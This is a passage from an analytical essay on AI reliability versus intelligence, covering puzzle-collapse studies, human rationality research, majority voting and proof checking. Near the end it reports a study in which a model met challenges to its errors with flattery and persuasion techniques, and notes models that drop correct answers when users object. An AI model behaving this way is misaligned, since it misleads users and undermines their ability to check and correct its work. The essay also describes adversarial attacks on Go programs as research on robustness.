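|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size is irrelevant, so he has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were matching patterns from their training data, where a detail like this usually calls for a subtraction. The models' results also varied when only the names in a question changed, which the researchers say they would not expect from "a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding".

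The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score didn't drop, and many of the other drops are small for a test based on 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the drops are not statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

Gemma2-9B seems to have handled some kinds of question dependably and others only some of the time. The argument from trivial variations leaves out this possibility because it treats understanding as all or nothing. The model averaged 79%, and its scores on the 50 sets of questions had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If it had fully grasped 79 kinds of question and none of the others, it would have scored 79 on every set, and the standard deviation would have been zero. If it had a 79% chance on every question,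 the standard deviation would have been $\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4$ points. The actual figure of about 3 points lies between these two cases.

The irrelevant clauses are much stronger evidence, because chance can't explain losses of 19 to 67 points. Scores generally didn't recover when models were first shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, although some weaker models improved a lot. But adding a clause is a less trivial change than swapping a name, because people usually expect every detail in a word problem to matter. Some of the questions were also awkward. One asked how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. We would need to give children the same questions to know how many would ignore the extra clause.

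These results come from 2024 models and are out of date. In the 2026 Princeton study, rewording the instructions reduced performance much less for Gemini 3.5 Flash than for Gemini 2.5 Flash on GAIA, whose tasks are much harder than school arithmetic. Sensitivity to wording has therefore decreased in that line of models but has not disappeared.

### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on larger and larger versions of a puzzle while keeping its rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse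 at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no real difference. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they were well within their output limits.

The paper, from researchers at Apple, quickly drew a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which the model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross, but the study had marked models wrong for failing to find a solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from a revised version, but replied that the models mostly failed with only three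 pairs, when the solution takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but stopped because the list of moves was too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255, long before length became a problem. Random token choice doesn't explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at eight disks with the temperature at zero, but the model still solved 18% of these puzzles with random sampling.

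Lawsen's best evidence is that models nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. This is possible, but it also weakens their own case. If a model can write down the correct method and still can't follow it for 255 moves, it may be failing to carry out the method.

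In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so answer length couldn't be the obstacle, and the model still struggled at about eight disks. But given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes almost 200 crossings but little planning, since one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, when very few sequences of crossings work.

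### Does an abrupt collapse mean that reasoning has stopped?

Models released up to late 2025 still showed this collapse in accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that a model following a real method should get worse gradually, while one relying on rules of thumb should collapse.

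The paper's own arithmetic undermines this test, because rare slips compound over a long task. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move of the Tower of Hanoi right would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its error rate per move stays the same, but it solves far fewer puzzles because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The paper's finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is stronger evidence of a lack of understanding, because a general ability to plan should help with many kinds.

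Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed explanation of the same kind. A model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. They suggest that it does this slightly imprecisely, and that in a long run of similar tokens the small errors add up until a wrong token wins. Their formula for accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

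where $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ is a rate of noise, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version. When $q = 2$, this simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models from 2025. It usually fitted the results well, even when the prompt explained the method, but it failed completely on one task. This could explain why Shojaee and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave models the method, since instructions about what to do next don't necessarily make a model's attention more precise.

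One of Apple's results is harder to explain as noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake, but failed within 50 moves when there were twelve disks. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. If the model was following the shortest route, it failed with twelve disks on moves it got right with ten. It may have reasoned differently about the two puzzles before answering, but this still looks much more like the pupil's failure on the second equation than the collapse does.

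### Superhuman players with simple weaknesses

The board game Go is an extreme case, because the best programs play far better than any person. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to search for weaknesses in such programs, and it beat them with a simple but unusual strategy. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attempts to fix the problem. The researchers wanted a program that would not make mistakes a person could easily correct, and that no opponent could reliably beat with only a little training.

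One defence protected a Go program against the original attack, but the researchers then retrained the attacker with only 8% of the computing power the defence had used, and it won again with a slight variant of its old strategy. Go ought to be a good place to defend against such attacks, because the programs' average play is already superhuman and they learn by playing against an opponent who is trying to win.

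This is good evidence that very high average skill can coexist with systematic failure. It also fits the argument from trivial variations, since a player who understood why she had lost would not lose to almost the same trick again. But a Go program has no general intelligence, and this one faced an opponent built to find its worst positions. Most people who use a chatbot aren't looking for wording that will break it, so a model could be dependable in ordinary use and still have weaknesses of this kind. A bank still has to worry about these weaknesses because some of its customers will try to find them.

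### Jagged intelligence and poor generalisation

Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" describes how unevenly a model performs across tasks that people find about equally hard, but it doesn't explain why. One possible explanation draws on his point that training works best on checkable answers. A model's skill may improve where developers can train it and spread only partly to similar tasks.

In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that models generalise far worse than people do. If he is right, poor generalisation could explain both why models perform unevenly across tasks and why they fail on trivial variations of a task. Someone who learned to drive in a small car can usually manage a van after a few minutes, but a learner who generalised poorly would need separate lessons for the van, and perhaps for the same car in a different colour.

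A system that generalises poorly can still become reliable with enough practice, just as the poor learner could drive every vehicle on the road after enough lessons. Developers can give a model far more practice than any person gets, so Sutskever's claim is compatible with models that rarely fail at common tasks. The claim is also one of degree, and GPT-6 Astra's success in physics shows that its abilities extend to new problems in a field where it has had a lot of practice. The claim matters most for tasks that developers did not foresee, which most definitions of general intelligence also include.

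### What would count against each side?

People who think inconsistent answers show a gap in intelligence have to predict which failures will persist as models improve. Otherwise, they can replace each example with a harder one once models overcome it. GPT-4o already handled new names and numbers, and o1-preview was much better than GPT-4o at ignoring irrelevant clauses, so neither failure looks permanent. A useful prediction would be that models will keep failing on variations unlike their training data, even as their scores on familiar versions approach 100%.

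Shojaee and colleagues made a suggestion of this kind, that models might have done badly at River Crossing because larger puzzles are rare on the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs counts against this, since worked solutions for 100 pairs must be rarer still. But the larger boat made that puzzle much easier to plan, so the result doesn't settle the question.

People who see unreliability as an engineering problem separate from understanding have to explain why repairs so often fail to transfer. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It improved slightly on new questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two extra clauses. Similarly, the defended Go program resisted the attack it had been prepared for but lost to a closely related one. If every repair covers only the cases used to make it, developers are teaching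 the system more cases, as we would expect if it lacked the underlying principle.

Some remedies do work more widely. Thinking before answering helped with long tasks, and two reasoning models were among those that contradicted themselves least about concepts. But thinking also helps with hard problems, so its success supports the single-scale view at least as much as the idea that reliability can be repaired separately.

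On this evidence, models seem to have real methods that work over a narrower range than a person's would, and the range seems to widen as they improve. The evidence does not support the conclusion that they understand nothing. The narrower range is still a gap in generality, so part of their unreliability is a limit of their intelligence. The slips that build up over hundreds of repetitive moves are different, because a model can make them while following a method it could state correctly.

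Researchers could test this by training a 2026 model to ignore irrelevant remarks about the size of fruit until it never made the mistake, then testing it on irrelevant remarks about last year's prices. If the improvement carried over, the engineering view would have a good example of a repair that transfers. If the model needed separate training on prices, and then on donations, the sceptics would have a much better case than the small models of 2024 give them.

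## Do intelligence and reliability come apart in people?

People are the one example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so both sides use them as evidence. Chen and colleagues excuse fabrication in models partly because people have false memories too, while their critics think people make a different kind of mistake. Psychologists have measured how closely intelligence is related to several kinds of reliability. It correlates fairly strongly with sound reasoning overall and weakly with how steady people's reactions are, and its correlation with conscientiousness and some biases is close to zero.

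### Intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, from rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, illustrate the difference with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 in total, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5p. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made this mistake, although they could do the arithmetic. They gave the first answer that came to mind and didn't check it.

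Other errors come from missing knowledge. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. But out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive by mistake, so the chance is about one in 51, or 2%. Someone who has never learned to allow for how rare a disease is could easily get this wrong even after thinking hard.

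Stanovich and West report correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so intelligence accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation between people. It is even more weakly related to *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In one of their experiments, students in the United States read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students of above-average intelligence showed as much of this bias as the others.

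More intelligent people are better at avoiding bias when researchers explicitly tell participants to set their own beliefs aside. Intelligence therefore seems to help people override a bias once they know they should, but not to notice that they should.

Critics think Stanovich exaggerates the separation. He, West and Maggie Toplak later combined 20 tests of rational thinking into one assessment, which they introduced in *The Rationality Quotient*. In his review of the book, Ritchie (2017) pointed out that the total score correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal tests of the kind found in IQ tests. The two scores therefore share about 48% of their variance, which is a large overlap for an ability that intelligence tests are said to miss.

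Both sets of figures can be right. If each of $n$ tests has a correlation of $r$ with intelligence and $c$ with every other test, their total has a correlation with intelligence of

$$R = \frac{nr}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}}.$$

With 20 tests, $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.15$, the result is 0.68. Whether someone falls for a particular bias depends on many things besides intelligence, such as having seen a similar puzzle before, but these influences largely cancel out over 20 tests. An employer who hires an intelligent applicant can expect better reasoning overall, but can't tell which biases the applicant will avoid.

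In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common and removes the measurement error in each. Among 331 people, rationality and general intelligence had a strong but far from perfect correlation of 0.54. Part of the correlation came from *attention control*, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress an automatic response.

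These tests mostly reveal errors that people make in a predictable direction. They don't show whether someone would give the same answer twice, and they reveal little about how carefully they work. Psychologists usually measure care with questionnaires about conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised, hard-working and dependable. *Personality and intelligence* (2022), a meta-analysis covering 162,636 people, found hardly any relation between this trait and intelligence, so a knowledgeable but careless accountant is not unusual. But the questionnaires measure how careful people say they are, and people's actual error rates might be more closely related to intelligence.

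### The worst performance rule

Research on reaction times gives some support to the view that unreliability is a sign of lower intelligence. Psychologists ask people to repeat a very simple task many times, such as pressing a key to show which way an arrow points, and sort each person's response times from fastest to slowest. *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* (Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues, 2020) analysed data in which students averaged 0.39 seconds for the fastest fifth of their responses to the arrows and 0.64 seconds for the slowest fifth. The *worst performance rule* is the finding that people's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do.

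*A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019) combined 19 studies with 3,767 participants. The correlations are negative because more intelligent people respond faster. We calculated the last column by assuming that intelligence and response times follow a normal distribution.

| Responses | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is faster |
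|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fastest | −0.18 | −0.27 to −0.08 | 56% |
| Average | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 | 59% |
| Slowest | −0.33 | −0.41 to −0.24 | 61% |

The correlation between response time and intelligence increases mostly between people's fastest responses and their average, and is only slightly stronger for their slowest responses. Schubert therefore suggested renaming the worst performance rule the "not-best performance" rule.

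Lapses of attention are a popular explanation for why less intelligent people occasionally respond very slowly, but they are unlikely to fully explain it. To the extent that this explanation is right, staying on task is part of what makes people intelligent, and reliability is hard to separate from intelligence. Welhaf and colleagues found that students whose minds wandered more often were especially slow on their slowest responses. But working memory capacity, closely related to intelligence, predicted the average and the slowest responses about equally well.

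Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation directly in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*. In a sample of 85 adults, the rule disappeared when they controlled for both self-reported lapses and an objective measure of them. In a much larger sample of students, they had only self-reports, which explained very little of the rule.

Another explanation needs no lapses at all. In the *diffusion model*, a person gathers noisy evidence about which key to press until she has enough to decide. Let $a$ be the amount of evidence she needs, $v$ the average rate at which she gathers it, and $s$ the amount of noise. In the simplest version, with a single possible response, her decision times have

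$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{v}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{s\sqrt{a}}{v^{3/2}}.$$

Halving $v$, the rate of gathering evidence, doubles the average response time but makes the times about 2.8 times as spread out, so it slows the slowest responses most. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* describes earlier research in which this one ability could account for the rule. That would be a human version of the single-scale view, since the same ability would determine both someone's usual and worst performance.

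The worst performance rule doesn't show that intelligent people rarely make mistakes. The tasks are so easy that people seldom get them wrong, and Welhaf and colleagues counted only correct responses, so the slow responses were delays rather than errors. The correlation is also weak. In nearly 40% of pairs of people who differ in intelligence, the less intelligent person's slow responses are faster than the other person's.

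### Inconsistent experts and false memories

Competent professionals are far less consistent than their employers expect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked many underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for the same cases. Executives most often guessed that two underwriters would differ by 10%, he told Issues in Science and Technology (2022). But the median difference was 55%, according to *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%.

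The blogger Jason Collins explains that this measure is the difference between two judgements divided by their average. If two underwriters' premiums average $10,000, a 55% difference means one charges $7,250 and the other $12,750.

Underwriters who disagree with each other are more like two different models than like one chatbot that changes its answer. People who judge the same case twice are a closer comparison to the chatbot. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that one person's judgements of the same case also vary. In a 2016 article, he and three colleagues reported that when software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their estimates of how long it would take differed by 71% on average. People don't usually conclude from this that the developers lack general intelligence. However, pricing a policy and estimating a project are matters of judgement, with no agreed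 answer to look up, so inconsistency in them is easier to excuse than inconsistency about a fact such as the year in which England last won a trophy.

People also make things up without knowing it. In 1995, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream". The word "sleep" was not on the list, but it is closely associated with all of them. Students wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another, and they often said they remembered hearing it. Many other researchers have replicated the result.

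This supports Chen and colleagues' point, since people with normal intelligence can sincerely report something that never happened. But Roediger and McDermott designed the lists to produce this error, and the false memory preserves the gist of what the students heard. A model makes a more serious mistake when it names a scientific paper that its supposed author never wrote.

### Do models fabricate less than people?

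In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", as BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* reports. He was arguing that hallucination would not prevent Anthropic from reaching AGI.

The evidence for the first half of his claim is thin. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) mentions internal tests in which Claude 3.5 did better than people on factual quizzes, but it gives no scores and does not explain how the tests worked. Benchmarks for fabrication usually compare models with one another, so they can't show whether models fabricate less than people do.

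A higher quiz score would not be enough to show that a model is more reliable than a person. Someone who attempted only ten of every hundred SimpleQA questions and got seven right would know far less than GPT-5, but would make only three false statements per hundred questions, compared with GPT-5's 44. If she had to answer every question, she would probably make many more false statements than GPT-5. Amodei acknowledged that the comparison depends on how it is measured, and here it depends mainly on whether people may say "I don't know".

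Direct comparisons of people and AI models on other kinds of error have given mixed results. On the car-wash question, people did about as well as GPT-5 and much better than GPT-5.2. On GAIA, people typically get more questions right than Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 92% on Humanity's First Exam might not be worse than a person's score. A person who gets one in every 200 easy questions wrong, roughly the rate METR took from research on trivial tasks, has a 92% chance of answering 16 in a row correctly but only a 61% chance of answering 100. Whether Astra was more reliable than such a person therefore depends on how many attempts the exam required for each family of questions. Google DeepMind could find out by giving people the same test.

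### Do people fail in better ways?

Critics argue that even if people and models failed equally often, people's failures would be easier to tolerate because people often notice their mistakes. People do notice some mistakes but not others. The students who said 10p could have found their error by adding two numbers, but the people who remembered hearing "sleep" often had no sense that they were guessing. Models can also judge their own answers to some extent, though this ability varies a good deal between them.

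Models and people may differ more in how they respond to criticism. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group challenged errors in a model's output. Instead of correcting the errors, the model used flattery and other persuasion techniques, and it did so more as they pushed harder. Other models give up a correct answer when a user objects. In either case, users can't find out whether an answer is right by challenging it. People can be stubborn or submissive too, and the research on myside bias suggests that intelligence doesn't stop them from defending a bad position, but we usually know which of our colleagues are stubborn or submissive.

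Critics have a stronger argument when they say that people learn from their mistakes. A new employee who files an invoice in the wrong place will usually remember the correction the next day. A chatbot's network does not change during a conversation, so unless the software around it saves the correction, the chatbot may make the same mistake with the next customer. Developers can correct a later version for all its users at once, but the fix often doesn't work in similar cases.

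But people learn only if they find out they were wrong. An underwriter rarely finds out, because one expensive claim doesn't prove the premium was too low, and she seldom sees what a colleague would have charged. This may be why the underwriters differed so much and why the executives had no idea that they did.

The other complaint is that models fail in more surprising ways, which is also the second half of Amodei's claim. Many human errors are easy to anticipate. Roediger and McDermott knew in advance which word their students would falsely remember, and anyone who sets the bat-and-ball puzzle knows that the usual wrong answer is 10p. We also expect people to make mistakes mainly on hard problems. What people find hard is a less dependable guide to where models will fail, since Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty for models between tasks that take people 2 minutes and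 those that take 30.

But some human failures are also hard to anticipate. The executives underestimated the disagreement between their underwriters by a factor of more than five. Model failures may also become somewhat less surprising as people gain experience with models, although new versions with different weaknesses come out every few months. For now, the difference affects how people check the work. A manager who reviews only a new underwriter's most difficult policies will probably catch most of her serious mistakes. If she checks a model the same way, she may miss a serious mistake on an easy policy, such as a small flower shop priced as a major fire risk.

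## Can a dependable system be built from an unreliable model?

Engineers often build dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. In 1956, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes that burned out, the mathematician John von Neumann published an analysis of how to do this for computing. In the simplest version, three copies of a circuit work out the same yes-or-no signal, and a voting device passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the device reverses its output with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is wrong with probability

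$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If each input is wrong 10% of the time ($\eta = 0.1$) and each voting device fails 1% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), one vote lowers the error rate to 3.7%. Feeding three such results into another voting device lowers it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1%. It never falls below 1%, because the last device fails that often. If the devices fail more than one time in six, further voting moves the error rate towards 50%.

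The same idea can work for language models, but only if their errors are mostly independent and whatever combines or checks their answers is dependable.

### When several answers are better than one

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times and has an 80% chance of being right each time. If its errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.8^i\,0.2^{5-i} \approx 0.94.$$

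If the five answers are always right or wrong together, the figure stays at 80%. Real models usually fall in between. A model might have a misconception that makes every answer wrong on 10% of questions, while on the rest each answer is independently right 89% of the time. A single answer is still right about 80% of the time, but a majority of five is right 89% of the time, and more votes can't raise that above 90%.

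Asking different models does not fully solve this, because they share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

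These figures may make the problem look worse than it is. Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Two good models will also agree when the answer key is mistaken, because both will give the right answer and be marked wrong. Still, anyone who treats agreement between two leading models as independent confirmation will trust it too much. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that agents running on one model tend to fail together, so engineers can't multiply their separate failure rates to find the chance that all of them fail.

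Voting makes a model less reliable when its most common answer is wrong. If a model is right about a yes-or-no question only 40% of the time, the majority of five answers will be right only 32% of the time. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that voting also does little for computer code, because two correct programs can look quite different and so fail to form a majority. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, choosing among five samples by vote raised the success rate by only two percentage points. Running the programs to see whether they work is a better way to choose.

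### A million steps without an error

Voting is most useful on long tasks, where small error rates compound. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried it on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which single reasoning models had collapsed at about eight disks, or 255 moves. Their system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. For each move, the system follows this procedure:

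1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then uses the winning position for the next move.

Let $p$ be the chance that a vote is right, $k$ the required lead and $s$ the number of moves. If the right answer has only one wrong rival, and votes are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is

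$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Required lead | Each vote right 99% of the time | Each vote right 99.9% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, $s$, so the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. Doubling the length of a task slightly more than doubles its cost. The 20-disk run took at least three replies per move, or more than three million replies. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered.

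The cost stays low only if the steps are small. If each vote covered 10,000 moves instead of one, and the error rate per move were 0.1%, the formula implies that the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much, because nearly every reply would contain a mistake.

The errors were not fully independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model made an early mistake, wrote "maybe the stacks are not as we think", and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

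One move still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read a list in the wrong order and tried to put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was much smaller. If most replies had contained this mistake, more votes would only have confirmed it.

One obvious objection is that the researchers supplied the plan. The prompt told the model to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. Each call only had to apply this rule, which a few lines of ordinary code could do perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise credits the result to general engineering principles, namely dividing a task into small parts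 and adding redundancy.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide up the work itself. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini voted on how to break multiplication problems into simpler ones. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This partly answers the objection, but breaking up a multiplication is taught in school, and dividing up a project that nobody has done before is much harder.

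The million-step result helps explain the earlier collapse. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate per move barely changed as the researchers added disks. This suggests single models fail on larger puzzles at least partly because errors accumulate over hundreds of moves, rather than because each move becomes harder to work out.

### What a proof checker adds

With a good enough checker, the model doesn't have to be right most of the time. A mathematics solver that is right one time in three is enough if it can try repeatedly, because a perfect checker would pick out a right answer. An imperfect checker helps least on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted answers are right if the model is right a third of the time, but only 17% are if the model is right once in a hundred attempts.

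Mathematical proofs have a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every logical step. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten new results, and OpenAI's model had put the argument for each one into Lean.

The next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an unreleased model, which the company had given about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November. OpenAI described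 the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, Retraction Watch reported. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs and correct statements. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure counts only the errors OpenAI found first.

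Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. To measure how much Lean helps, someone would have to count later corrections separately for results with and without a Lean version.

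Mathematicians have to check the remaining proofs by slower or weaker methods. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of such research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Another model can check a proof quickly, but it may be wrong. When the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the prominent October results, the model called it a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). This doesn't show that the result is wrong. Models that check other models can also be too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge gives weaker models too much credit because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

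Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what its writer intended, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. In 2022, a reader noticed that a school algebra problem OpenAI had released had an $f$ where there should have been a $g$. Polu (2022), who worked on the release, agreed that the slip made the problem much easier, although the proof of the altered statement was valid.

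Lean doesn't check whether a result is original either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in August used earlier ideas without properly citing them. Writing a Lean proof can also be laborious. The research organisation Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep result, while the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

### Research that no program can check

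Most work has nothing like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results and rejected both.

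Two papers are a small sample, and researchers might undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Still, it makes sense that the agents did better at engineering. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong and keep correcting it. But an experiment may run perfectly, with no error message, and still fail to answer the question.

The agents' failure looks at least partly like a limit on capability, much like the failure of METR's models to design useful evaluations. The lack of a checker doesn't explain all of it, because a vote or a checker can only select from an agent's attempts and can't produce a worthwhile answer if none of them contains one.

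### Training a model to state its confidence

When nobody can check every answer, it helps to know which ones most need checking. Training that rewards only right answers encourages confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state their confidence and added a penalty for getting it wrong. If $q$ is the stated confidence, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

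$$\text{reward} = c - (q-c)^2.$$

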